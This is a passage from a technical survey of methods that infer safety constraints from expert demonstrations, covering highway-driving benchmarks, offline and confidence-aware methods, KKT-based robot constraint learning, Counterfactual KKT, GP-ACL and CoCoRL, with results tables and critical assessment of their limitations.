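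With the network's constraint, both new robots performed as well as experts. Constraints from two comparison methods also kept the robots out of the forbidden region, but ruled out so much else that they earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraint. The new robots' performance with the network's constraint is good evidence that the network had learned about the region and not just how the expert walked, though a single number describes the region's boundary.

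### The term that favours few constraints

Like the greedy algorithm without its stopping rule, the gradient alone would go on to close path D and everything else that the experts didn't do. To prevent this, the researchers add a term to the objective:

$$R(\theta) = -\delta \sum_{\tau} \big(1-\phi_\theta(\tau)\big)$$

The sum runs over the demonstrations and the policy's sampled runs, and $\delta$ is a constant with $0 \le \delta < 1$. The term penalizes every reduction in feasibility, so a reduction has to improve the explanation enough to outweigh the penalty.

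In a simplified version, each closed path adds a penalty of 0.1. Closing A and B adds 0.2 to the penalty and raises the log-likelihood by 2.39, so it is worthwhile. Closing D adds 0.1 and raises the log-likelihood by only 0.018, so D stays open. As with the stopping threshold, D stays open whether or not the footbridge is rotten.

### The highway benchmark

Researchers had mostly tested these methods on grids and simulated robots of their own choosing, which made the results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common set of tests, including one on highway driving. The highway test uses HighD, a dataset of drone recordings of traffic on German highways, which Liu and colleagues cut into 3,041 short scenarios. In each run, the learner takes over one car and must reach a destination without leaving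 the road, hitting another car or running out of time. The other cars move as they did in the recording.

The benchmark has two constraints, which the learner doesn't know. One limits the car's speed to 40 m/s (144 km/h), and the other requires at least 20 metres between cars.

The demonstrations came from reinforcement learning agents trained with full knowledge of the true limit, although Liu and colleagues describe the task as learning from human drivers' trajectories. The researchers discarded any run in which an agent broke the limit. Nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey, so with human demonstrations there would have been no way to check a learner's answer. Humans supplied only the surrounding traffic and the starting conditions.

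The recorded drivers did not obey stricter versions of the benchmark's rules. Liu and colleagues tried a speed limit of 35 m/s, but in many scenarios the car was already going faster than that when the run began. They also tried a minimum gap of 60 metres, which matches the common advice to stay two seconds behind at 30 m/s. Agents given this rule kept driving off the road to maintain the gap. The researchers settled on 20 metres, or two thirds of a second at 30 m/s, because agents could learn to keep that distance.

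The benchmark compares four methods:

- **GACL** trains a network to tell the experts' steps from the learner's and subtracts a penalty from the reward for steps that don't look like the experts'.
- **BC2L** also trains such a network, but uses its output as a constraint.
- **MECL** is the maximum-entropy loop described above.
- **VICRL**, which Liu and colleagues developed themselves, learns a probability distribution over the feasibility of each step instead of a single value. The policy has to satisfy constraints sampled from this distribution, which makes it more cautious.

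The table shows the share of runs in which the trained policy broke the true limit, and the average reward it collected before any violation.

| Method | Broke speed limit | Reward (speed) | Broke distance limit | Reward (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 14% | −19.1 | 19% | −17.0 |
| BC2L | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| MECL | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| VICRL | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

GACL broke the limits least often, but it drove off the road far more than the other methods, so its driving can hardly be called safe. Of the other three, VICRL had the lowest violation rates, though it still broke the speed limit in about a quarter of its runs and the distance limit in almost a third. The rewards of these three methods had standard deviations of 10 to 12, so the differences between their rewards mean little. Liu and colleagues add that none of the methods prevented collisions well,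 especially under the distance constraint. When both limits applied at once, rewards fell considerably but violation rates stayed about the same.

These are poor results for what should have been an easy case. The demonstrators maximised the same reward that the learner used, none of the demonstrations broke the limit, and each limit was a simple threshold. Human drivers have different goals and habits, and nobody removes their violations from the data. The benchmark shows whether a method can recover a rule built into a machine, but provides almost no evidence that the method could recover the rules people follow on a real highway.

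In a separate test with a simulated two-legged robot, Liu and colleagues added violations to 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations. The learners' violation rates rose as the share increased. MECL was the most robust, but even its performance dropped sharply at 80%.

Most methods imitated the expert's behaviour well on small grids, but when the researchers drew the learned constraint next to the true one, the two differed considerably. The learned constraint was usually too large, even though MECL and VICRL include terms that favour small ones. A policy that behaves like the expert is therefore weak evidence that the learned constraint is right.

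### Learning without driving

The loop begins with a policy that has little or no information about the constraint, so its first runs do what the experts avoided. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real road the learner would have to speed and tailgate before it learned that good drivers avoid both. A good simulator may be hard to build for some systems, such as industrial plants, and for these *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* suggests learning from logs alone.

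*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) presents a method of this kind called ICSDICE. It looks for "superior distributions", patterns of behaviour that would earn more reward than the expert's. If the expert passed up such behaviour, something in it was probably forbidden. The training loop uses the same reasoning but finds the higher-reward behaviour by trying it out, whereas ICSDICE has to estimate it from existing records.

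The usual way to do this is to reweight the records. Suppose the car exceeds 40 m/s in 2% of the recorded steps, but would do so in 20% of steps under a faster policy. Each of those recorded steps then counts ten times in the estimate of the faster policy's behaviour.

Reweighting works only if the records contain some instances of the behaviour in question. A log of careful drivers who never exceed 40 m/s has no fast steps to reweight, so an offline method needs data from less careful drivers as well, and those drivers took the risk when the data were recorded. *SafeDICE*, another offline method, also needs some demonstrations that people have identified as bad, along with an unlabelled mixture of others. It learns a policy that imitates the mixture without the bad behaviour.

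### When there are few demonstrations

Like the greedy algorithm, a single network does not indicate how uncertain its answer is. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose the probability $\lambda$, such as 90%, that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one.

The method interprets the feasibility of a run as the share of people who would judge it safe. This share is unknown, so the method models it with a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. A neural network compares the run with each demonstration and estimates how much that demonstration counts for or against the run being safe. The method then uses the $1-\lambda$ quantile, a value that the true share exceeds with probability $\lambda$.

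Suppose that, according to the network, a manoeuvre closely resembles $n$ demonstrations and there is no evidence against it. With a uniform prior, the 10% quantile is $0.1^{1/(n+1)}$, which is 0.56 after three demonstrations, 0.81 after ten and 0.98 after a hundred. The corresponding means are 0.80, 0.92 and 0.99, so someone who used the mean would treat the manoeuvre as fairly safe after only three demonstrations. Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99% lowers the value after ten demonstrations from 0.81 to 0.66.

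More demonstrations therefore loosen the constraint, so the user can tell when there are enough by setting a target for how much reward the policy should earn. If the best policy under the cautious constraint earns less than that, Subramanian and colleagues collect more demonstrations and try again.

The guarantee depends on the network's counts fairly measuring the evidence. The network has to estimate, for example, how far a lane change on a dry road supports the same lane change in the rain, and no formula ensures that the estimate is correct. The method also calculates the quantile separately for each run, so even if the counts are right, 90% confidence means that about one in ten of these values is too permissive.

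### Exploring until the answer is accurate enough

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, accept that demonstrations can't single out one constraint. They estimate a feasible cost set instead, which contains the cost functions that explain the expert's behaviour with as few forbidden actions as possible. To find it, they divide the possible actions in each state into three groups:

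- The expert sometimes takes the action, so it must be allowed.
- The expert never takes the action, although taking it once and then following the expert would earn more reward, so it must break the constraint.
- The expert never takes the action and it would earn no more reward, so there is no need to forbid it.

To sort the actions, the learner has to know how the environment responds to each of them and what the expert does. Yue and colleagues work out how many samples this takes. Their first algorithm, BEAR, goes where its estimate of the cost is most uncertain. With high probability, it estimates the set to within an error of $\varepsilon$ in accumulated cost after at most

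$$n \le \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\check\sigma^2\, S A}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

samples. Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\check\sigma$ depends on the rewards, the costs and $\gamma$. The symbol $\tilde{O}$ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and doubling the number of states takes twice as many. The definition of $\check\sigma$ divides by $(1-\gamma)^2$ and by the smallest non-zero difference in reward between following the expert and departing from the expert once. Increasing $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the bound by about a million if everything else stays the same. If the reward difference is ten times smaller, the bound grows about a hundredfold, because it takes more data to tell whether the expert gave up any reward.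 For the highway task, with its 76 continuous measurements, $S$ would be so large that the bound has no practical use.

The second algorithm, PCSE, explores only with policies that could still be optimal. Yue and colleagues compared both algorithms with four other strategies, including random exploration, on four grids where 5% of actions were replaced by random ones. All six reached similar performance, but PCSE needed the fewest samples. On two of the grids, the final estimate didn't match the true constraint, because some forbidden cells had no effect on the expert's best route. PCSE also worked in a simulated maze with continuous positions.

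The bound doesn't solve the problem of having only a fixed record, though. It limits the number of samples the learner collects by moving around, which could take it into dangerous states. The learner also observes what the expert would do in every state it visits, and a log of ordinary traffic doesn't contain that information.

### Judging single steps instead of whole runs

In the training loop, the feasibility of a run is the product of the feasibilities of its steps. Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that this can mislead the learner in two ways.

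The product of the step feasibilities can be too strict a score. If 99 steps of a run have a feasibility of 1 and one step has 0.01, the whole run scores 0.01. Nothing the car does after the bad step can improve the score, so the score provides little incentive to return to safety. Feasibilities slightly below 1 also lower the score sharply over a long run. A thousand steps at 0.99 each give a product of about 0.00004.

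It can also be too lenient. A step with a feasibility of 0.5 is as likely to be unsafe as safe, but it only halves the probability of the run. Under the maximum-entropy model, an extra reward of about 0.7 cancels this out, so the policy may go through doubtful states whenever doing so earns enough reward.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, propose a method called SafeQIL that judges each step separately. It builds on Q-learning, in which the learner estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action, meaning the total reward it can expect after taking that action. A classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state belongs among those the experts visited. In simplified form, the reward for a step becomes

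$$R = \phi(s)\,r(s,a) + \big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s) .$$

If the task reward is 1, a state with $\phi = 0.9$ gives a reward of 0.89, while one with $\phi = 0.1$ gives −1.97. A car that enters a doubtful state therefore loses reward for each step it stays there and gains by returning. To limit overestimates in unfamiliar states, SafeQIL's training also pushes down an action's estimated value when it is higher than the value at a similar demonstrated state.

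Unlike the highway benchmark, the tests used demonstrations from people, who controlled simulated vehicles with a keyboard. The four tasks were reaching a goal among obstacles, circling inside a boundary, pressing buttons and pushing an object. Each method learned from 40 demonstrations per task, none of which incurred a safety cost. The table gives the average reward and then the average cost per run. The imitation method learns only from how closely its behaviour resembles the demonstrations, and the unconstrained agent maximises reward alone.

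| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | Imitation | Unconstrained | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Button | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by between 30% and 92% compared with the unconstrained agent. It also had a lower cost on every task than the original training loop, which Papadopoulos and Vouros ran in two configurations. But VICRL was clearly safer on the circle task for almost the same reward. VICRL was also safer on the button task, though it failed to complete that task. SafeQIL earned a negative reward on two of the tasks, and on the button task its cost varied between training runs by more than its average. It was far less safe than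 the people it learned from.

It isn't clear how much the limit on optimism contributes. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed it on the goal task, the average cost fell from 34 to 29, but it varied much more between training runs, and the reward was slightly lower. Each version had only three training runs, so these differences may be due to chance.

The older methods' results are perhaps more informative about learning from people. On the goal task, VICRL had a higher cost than an agent given no demonstrations. On the pushing task, the human demonstrators got five times as much reward as the unconstrained agent. A learner that can't match the expert's reward will rarely find the higher-reward behaviour that constraint inference relies on.

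SafeQIL avoids some of these difficulties by not inferring a constraint. It outputs a policy and a score for how familiar each state looks. An engineer would still have no specification for verifying another controller or for finding out what minimum distance the demonstrators had kept.

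## Robot control: inferring constraints without unsafe data

The highway methods inferred what was forbidden by comparing careful drivers with less careful ones, in a simulator or in old records. For a robot arm that works next to people, there may be no good simulator and no record of unsafe behaviour. But a safe demonstration can still reveal a boundary if the demonstrator had a reason to cross it and stopped there.

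### How a demonstration reveals a boundary

Suppose a robot on a rail has to get as close as possible to position 3 without going past a limit $\theta$, which the learner doesn't know. The robot minimises $(x-3)^2$ subject to $x \le \theta$. In a demonstration, it stops at 2. Moving further would have brought it closer to 3, so the limit must be at 2.

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard tool from optimisation theory, turn this reasoning into equations. They give the constraint a multiplier $\lambda$, which measures how hard the constraint pushes back against the goal:

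$$x \le \theta, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\,(x-\theta) = 0, \qquad 2(x-3)+\lambda = 0 .$$

The conditions require, from left to right, that the robot stays within the limit, that the limit can only push the robot back, that it pushes only when the robot is touching it, and that this push balances the pull of the goal. At $x = 2$, the balance requires $\lambda = 2$. Since $\lambda$ isn't zero, the robot must be touching the limit, so $\theta = 2$. At $x = 3$, $\lambda$ is zero, and the demonstration shows only that $\theta$ is at least 3.

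The demonstration at 2 rules out limits that are too high as well as too low, which the three law-abiding cars could not do. The extra information comes from knowing the goal. If the robot's target had been 2, the multiplier would be zero and the limit could be anywhere from 2 upwards. The demonstrator also has to be good at the task. If a clumsy operator stopped at 2.9 for no reason, the equations would give a multiplier of 0.2 and put a limit at 2.9.

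### Better paths that nobody took

A real path has many points and may pass several obstacles. The 2018 method of Chou and colleagues infers forbidden cells from paths that the demonstrator passed up even though they score better on the task's objective, so it must first find those paths. The program starts from a demonstration and repeatedly changes it by a random amount in a random direction. It keeps the paths that score better than the demonstration and that the robot could physically follow.

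A path that scores better than the demonstration proves that at least one of the cells it crosses is forbidden, but not which one. If it crosses five cells that might each be safe or unsafe, it rules out only one of the 32 possible combinations, the one in which all five are safe. If it crosses just one such cell, that cell must be forbidden, which rules out half of the remaining combinations. Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of the demonstration fixed and change only a few points at a time. But a single changed point can be at most one step from places already known to be safe, so the method learns only the outer layer of a forbidden area.

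The program can learn much more if the constraint depends on something simpler than position. In one test, a simulated robot had to cross hilly ground and would slip if the slope reached 0.05. The program divided the possible slopes into steps of 0.005, instead of the map into cells, and recovered the limit exactly from a single demonstration.

### Solving for the boundary

*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) uses the KKT conditions instead of searching for paths that score better on the task objective. In the basic version, the designer supplies the form of the constraint, for example that the forbidden area is a box. The program then looks for box edges that make every demonstration satisfy the KKT conditions.

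Usually many boxes fit, and *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) uses the set of all of them to represent the remaining uncertainty. A point is certainly unsafe if every box that fits contains it, certainly safe if none does, and otherwise unknown. Chou and colleagues prove that the certain answers are correct if the designer has chosen the right form and the demonstrations satisfy the conditions exactly. A robot can then plan a path through certainly safe points, including places no demonstrator visited.

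The KKT conditions test only whether small changes would improve a path, so the demonstrator doesn't need to have found the best route. But this means each demonstration proves less. In one example, the demonstrations bend around a box, but an infinitely thin wall at the bend would explain them equally well, so the program can't establish that any area is forbidden. In another, two thin walls would explain the demonstrations, but the designer has specified a single box, so the program can rule out the walls and recover the true obstacle exactly.

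The program can also work when the demonstrator's cost is partly unknown, depending on what behaviour the possible costs could produce. It still recovered the obstacle with 20 unknown weights that all penalised distance. But when just two unknown weights could be negative, it could infer nothing, because the demonstrators might have preferred long routes in a room with no obstacle.

Chou and colleagues also applied the method to a seven-joint arm that serves drinks, using five human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. In about 17 seconds, the program solved for 15 numbers, including how far the arm could tilt a glass and how close it could come to a customer. People's movements are not exactly optimal, so the program minimised departures from some of the conditions instead of requiring them to hold. The proof no longer applies with this change, but Chou and colleagues report that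 the areas marked as certain still tended to lie inside the true ones.

### Counterfactual KKT

These methods need the robot's equations of motion, which may not be available for a complicated machine. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) train a neural network on the safe demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, uses this model to infer the constraint.

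If the designer knows the form of the constraint, the program can solve the KKT conditions as before, with the learned model in place of the true equations. Zhang and colleagues tried this on four simulated robots, with one demonstration each. A swimming robot and a quadcopter had to avoid round obstacles whose centres were known. The inferred radii were 0.22 and 8, compared with true values of 0.2 and 8. Two walking robots had to stay in front of position −3. The inferred limits were −2.98 for one and −2.05 for the other, whose demonstration fitted the optimality conditions less well. ICSDICE, the offline method from the highway section, also had records of worse behaviour, but it inferred limits of −1.23 and −3.99, the second of which would let the robot go almost a full unit too far.

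Zhang and colleagues also analyse how errors in the learned model affect the answer. Let $\hat\psi$ be the weights of the model's neural network and $\psi$ some slightly different weights. Let $z$ contain the inferred constraint and all the multipliers, and let $F(z,\psi)=0$ be the equations that determine them. Under certain smoothness conditions,

$$\|z(\psi)-z(\hat\psi)\| \le \big\|(\nabla_z F)^{-1}\nabla_\psi F\big\|\,\|\psi-\hat\psi\| + O\big(\|\psi-\hat\psi\|^2\big).$$

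The first factor on the right measures how sensitive the answer is to the model. The result holds only for changes small enough that no constraint starts or stops touching the demonstration.

Suppose that a command $x$ moves the robot on the rail to $gx$, that the limit applies to the command, and that the true value of $g$ is 1. After a demonstration with $x=2$, the multiplier is $2g(3-2g)$. If the learner overestimates $g$ by 10%, the multiplier falls from 2 to 1.76, but the inferred limit is still 2. If the learner overestimates $g$ by 50%, the robot seems to have reached its target already, so the multiplier is zero and the learner has no reason to infer a limit at 2.

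### When the form of the constraint is unknown

If nobody knows the form of the constraint, a second neural network $\hat c$ represents it, with positive values for forbidden states and actions. One part of the training loss comes from the KKT conditions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KKT}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\|\nabla \hat L\|^2 + w_p \max(\hat c,0)^2 + w_c\,(\tilde\lambda \hat c)^2 + w_a\,|\hat c|\Big]$$

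The average runs over the demonstrated steps, and the $w$'s are fixed weights. The function $\hat L$ combines the reward, the constraint and the learned model of motion. Its gradient is zero when the gradient of the reward term cancels those of the constraint and motion terms. The next two terms penalise marking a demonstrated step as forbidden and letting the constraint have an effect away from its boundary. The last term keeps the scores of demonstrated steps near zero, which prevents the network from scoring them all as extremely safe.

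This only approximates the KKT conditions. The exact conditions link each step to the next, but training with them caused numerical errors on two tasks and ruined performance on the others. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat each step separately and calculate the multiplier $\tilde\lambda$ directly from $\hat c$.

The demonstrations are all safe, so this loss contains little information about what is unsafe. The other part of the loss uses invented paths, called counterfactuals, that nobody ever has to carry out:

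1. The program takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and adds random noise to the actions to make 64 variations.
2. It uses the learned model to predict where each variation would lead, and does the same for the expert's original actions.
3. It scores each prediction by its reward plus an estimate $\hat V$ of the reward still to come:

$$J = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\, r(x_h,u_h) + \gamma^H\, \hat V(x_H), \qquad H=24 .$$

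4. It keeps the variations that score higher than the expert's actions and trains $\hat c$ until its average value along each of them exceeds a positive margin.

Without $\hat V$, a variation could score well by gaining a little reward now, even if it ended up in a bad position. Predicting the expert's actions with the same model makes the comparison fairer, because some of the model's errors affect both predictions.

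Zhang and colleagues prove that a variation with a higher score must break the constraint if the expert is globally optimal and both the model and $\hat V$ are exact. If the variation satisfied the constraint throughout, a robot could follow it, continue in the best permitted way, and earn more than the expert, contradicting the assumption that the expert is optimal.

As with the grid paths, this proves only that at least one step is forbidden, but the training raises the average over all 24 steps, which can make safe steps look unsafe. Zhang and colleagues checked the kept variations against the true constraints on five simulated robots. On every task, at least 92% of the variations contained a violation, and 75% to 100% of individual steps were forbidden, depending on the task. For a cheetah-like robot that had to stay in front of a certain position, none of the variations broke the limit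 at the first step, but 83% did at the last, so shorter variations would have missed many violations.

### Results against offline methods

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared the inferred forbidden area with the true one by dividing their overlap by the total area they covered together. The average was 0.71 for Counterfactual KKT, 0.43 for ICSDICE and 0.38 for SMODICE, an imitation method that they adapted to produce a map. For every method, they marked the highest-scoring 15% of the maze as forbidden, so the comparison shows how well each method located the obstacles but not whether it could estimate their size.

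Routes planned using Counterfactual KKT spent between 4% and 9% of their steps in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Even routes planned with the true map spent up to 6% of their steps there, because the robot cut across corners.

The tests on the five simulated robots are harder, with up to 27 numbers describing the robot's state. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000 in a run, that broke the hidden limit. In the last column, a neural network's estimate replaces the true reward.

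| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | With estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| Cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

With the true reward, Counterfactual KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on every task, although the results for the cheetah and the walker varied widely between training runs. It inferred the constraint from 50,000 expert steps, while ICSDICE also used 200,000 steps of worse behaviour.

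But the tests did use some unsafe data. Zhang and colleagues trained the policy they tested partly on the 200,000 steps, after removing those the inferred constraint marked as forbidden. Between 23% and 74% of these steps broke the true limit, depending on the task. The experiments therefore support learning a constraint from safe data, but they don't show that a robot could learn the whole task this way.

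Zhang and colleagues also used these steps to test each part of the loss separately. The table shows what share of the steps the resulting constraint would allow.

| Robot and hidden limit | Actually allowed | KKT part only | Counterfactuals only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 99% | 0% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 89% | 0% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 59% | 0% | 24% |
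| Cheetah, position | 51% | 39% | 0% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed | 26% | 69% | 0% | 20% |

The KKT part alone usually allowed too much, and the counterfactuals alone forbade everything. Combining them brought the allowed share closer to the true share, but it was too low on all five tasks.

A model can flag the right share of steps as forbidden but pick the wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how often a forbidden state scored higher than a permitted one, where guessing would give 50%. The result was 99% for the cheetah but only 62% for the ant's joint speeds and 60% for the hopper. Violations still fell sharply on the last two tasks.

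### What Counterfactual KKT depends on

The method needs a known reward with the right gradient as well as the right values, because the gradient determines how strongly the goal pulls the robot at the boundary. When the true reward was replaced with a neural network trained only to match its values, Counterfactual KKT did worse than ICSDICE on two of the five tasks. Violations fell on every task when the network was also trained to match the gradient. But this requires the true gradient, so it doesn't help a designer who doesn't know what the demonstrator wanted.

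The proof about counterfactuals also requires a better expert than the KKT conditions do. Suppose a driver always takes a familiar 30-minute route although a 25-minute route is open. The familiar route can satisfy the KKT conditions, because small changes might not improve it. But a learner that considers the faster route will wrongly conclude that something on it is forbidden. The experts in these tests were computer programs, so the method has not yet been tested on people, who have habits and make mistakes.

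Finally, the learned model must predict the results of actions the expert may never have taken. On the five robots, each action ranged from −1 to 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 2. Noise that large would push more than 60% of the actions to one of the two extremes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the counterfactuals depends on the model's accuracy away from the demonstrations. If the model wrongly predicts that a violent movement earns a high reward, the program will use that movement as an example of unsafe behaviour, even if it is useless rather than unsafe.

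### Choosing what to have demonstrated next

More demonstrations don't help if they never reach the boundary. If the robot on the rail always aims for 3 and the true limit is 4, any number of demonstrations will show only that the limit is at least 3. A single demonstration with a target of 5 is enough to identify the limit, because the robot stops at 4 with a positive multiplier of 2. A passive record may not include such a demonstration, since it contains only the tasks that people happened to do. A learner that chooses the task can produce one by placing the goal beyond a suspected boundary. Similarly, a learner of temporal-logic rules can query a particular formula.

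GP-ACL, the method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, makes this choice for robots whose equations of motion are known. It first finds where the existing demonstrations touched the unknown constraint's boundary. To do this, it sets the constraint's multiplier to zero at each point and checks whether the KKT conditions can still hold. If they can't, the robot must have been at the boundary, and the term missing from the conditions shows which way the boundary faces.

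GP-ACL then fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to these points and directions. The fit estimates the constraint everywhere, with uncertainty that grows with distance from the known boundary points. The program samples several plausible constraints from the distribution and finds the most uncertain point on the boundary of each. It then picks a start and a goal so that the shortest permitted path between them is likely to touch the boundary near that point. It adds the new demonstrations to the dataset and repeats these steps.

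In simulations of a small wheeled robot with three differently shaped obstacles, GP-ACL correctly classified 99.6% to 100% of 2,500 test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% when starts and goals were chosen randomly. For a quadcopter avoiding an hourglass-shaped obstacle, its accuracy was 99.2%, compared with 94.2% for random starts and goals, or about a seventh as many errors. Most of the difference for the wheeled robot was near the edges of the obstacles, where errors matter most for a robot taking the shortest route.

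GP-ACL also inferred obstacles for a seven-joint arm, both in simulation and with a real arm and a physical obstacle. The paper reports that GP-ACL was again more accurate than random choice, but gives no accuracy figures because a seven-dimensional space is hard to cover with test points. The evidence for the arm is mainly pictures of the inferred obstacles, so it is much weaker than the evidence for the simpler robots.

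Choosing which demonstrations to request can't always identify the constraint, as the three indistinguishable candidates on the 5 by 5 grid showed. The requests can also be risky, because the program asks for paths close to a boundary it doesn't know. For some requests, it required only a 30% probability that the starting point was safe. Someone who knows where the obstacle is can refuse such a request, but a robot that carried it out automatically might start inside the obstacle.

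The demonstrators in these experiments also kept their paths as short and smooth as the obstacles allowed, and GP-ACL relies on this. If a person keeps their hand farther from a hot stove than necessary because it feels safer, the program will place the boundary where the hand went, well away from the stove. More demonstrations from the same person would probably repeat the error.

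## Demonstrators with different unknown goals

Someone who always keeps their hand well away from a hot stove may be following a rule or may dislike the heat. Most methods for inferring constraints avoid this question by assuming the demonstrator's reward is known. Without that assumption, a learner can attribute the same behaviour to a goal, a constraint or a mix of both.

Suppose a driver always travels at exactly 80 km/h. Her reward may rise with her speed $v$ under a limit of 80, or there may be no limit and her reward may be $-(v-80)^2$, which is highest at 80. Both explanations predict 80 on every trip, so observing more trips would not distinguish them. The difference matters if the car gets a new owner who is in a hurry. A learner that had explained the 80 as a preference would replace it with the new owner's preference, and would have no speed limit to keep the car from driving at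 130.

Observing other drivers can help show whether there is a speed limit if they have different reasons for driving. Suppose one driver in ten would never exceed 80 by choice. If there is no limit and their tastes are independent, the chance that a courier, a late commuter and a tourist all stay below 80 is one in 1,000. If there is a limit of 80 and they obey it, all three will. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity about a person's reward. Some ambiguity remains if the drivers share a preference. For example, if all three drive the same model of van and stay below 80 because it rattles above that speed, their behaviour looks the same as if they were obeying a limit.

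### Why a shared penalty can fail

One could learn a single reward that explains all of the drivers' behaviour, including what they avoid, without a separate constraint. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider this approach for an expert whose constraint is known but whose reward is not. Such a reward can explain the expert's behaviour, but it may fail when the environment or the constraint changes.

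Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that there may be no single penalty that explains the behaviour of several demonstrators. For example, suppose a rule lets everyone drive fast on at most half of their trips. Ann gains 1 from each fast trip and Ben gains 2, so both drive fast on exactly half. With a penalty of 1 per fast trip, Ann would be indifferent to how often she drives fast, which is compatible with her behaviour, but Ben would still gain 1 and drive fast every time. A penalty of 2 would be compatible with Ben's behaviour, but then Ann would never drive fast.

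Even with Ann's record alone, a program that maximises the learned reward may break the rule, because with a penalty of 1, driving fast on every trip is as good for her as driving fast on half of them. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some problems every reward that fits the demonstrations has this defect.

### Mixtures of safe behaviour

Their own method, CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), doesn't try to work out what anyone wanted. It describes each demonstrator's policy $\pi$ by a list of averages, one for each feature of the behaviour:

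$$\mathbf f(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf f(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

For a driver, one feature could measure speeding and another tailgating, each on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (all the time). Lindner and colleagues assume that every cost is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights $\phi_j$ and an unknown limit $\xi_j$. A policy $\pi$ is safe if $\phi_j \cdot \mathbf f(\pi) \le \xi_j$ for every constraint $j$.

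Suppose Ann's averages are (0.2, 0.6) and Ben's are (0.6, 0.2), and both are safe. A car that tosses a coin before each trip, and then drives like Ann or like Ben, has averages of (0.4, 0.4). Whatever the weights are, its cost is halfway between Ann's and Ben's. Both of those are within the limit, so the car's cost is too. In general, if the car drives like Ann with probability $\lambda$,

$$\phi_j \cdot \big(\lambda\,\mathbf f(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf f(\pi_2)\big) \le \lambda \xi_j + (1-\lambda)\xi_j = \xi_j .$$

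It remains unknown whether the point (0.6, 0.6) is safe. It is unsafe if the rule is that the two numbers may add up to at most 0.8, but safe if the rule is that each number may be at most 0.6. Ann and Ben comply with both rules, so their records don't show which one applies.

With $k$ demonstrators, CoCoRL allows a policy if its averages are a mixture of theirs:

$$\mathbf f(\pi) = \lambda_1\,\mathbf f(\pi_1) + \dots + \lambda_k\,\mathbf f(\pi_k).$$

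The $\lambda$'s must be nonnegative and add up to 1. These policies form the set $\mathcal S$. The theorem is that every policy in $\mathcal S$ is safe if all the demonstrators are safe, the costs are linear in features the designer has listed, and the averages are exact. It doesn't require known rewards, a model of the environment or competent demonstrators. A driver who takes pointless detours is as useful as an expert, provided she is safe. It also doesn't matter whether a driver avoided something because of a rule or a personal preference, since CoCoRL forbids it either way.

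The edges of $\mathcal S$ are linear inequalities, so the program can turn them into costs and limits for an ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm. An engineer can then use the specification with a new goal.

### The price in over-restriction

CoCoRL also excludes (0.2, 0.2), although a driver with those averages speeds no more than Ann and tailgates no more than Ben. The method has no information that lower values are safer. The features could have been things that safe drivers do more often, such as checking their mirrors. A designer who knows the direction of each feature could add that information, but whether (0.6, 0.6) is safe would still be unknown.

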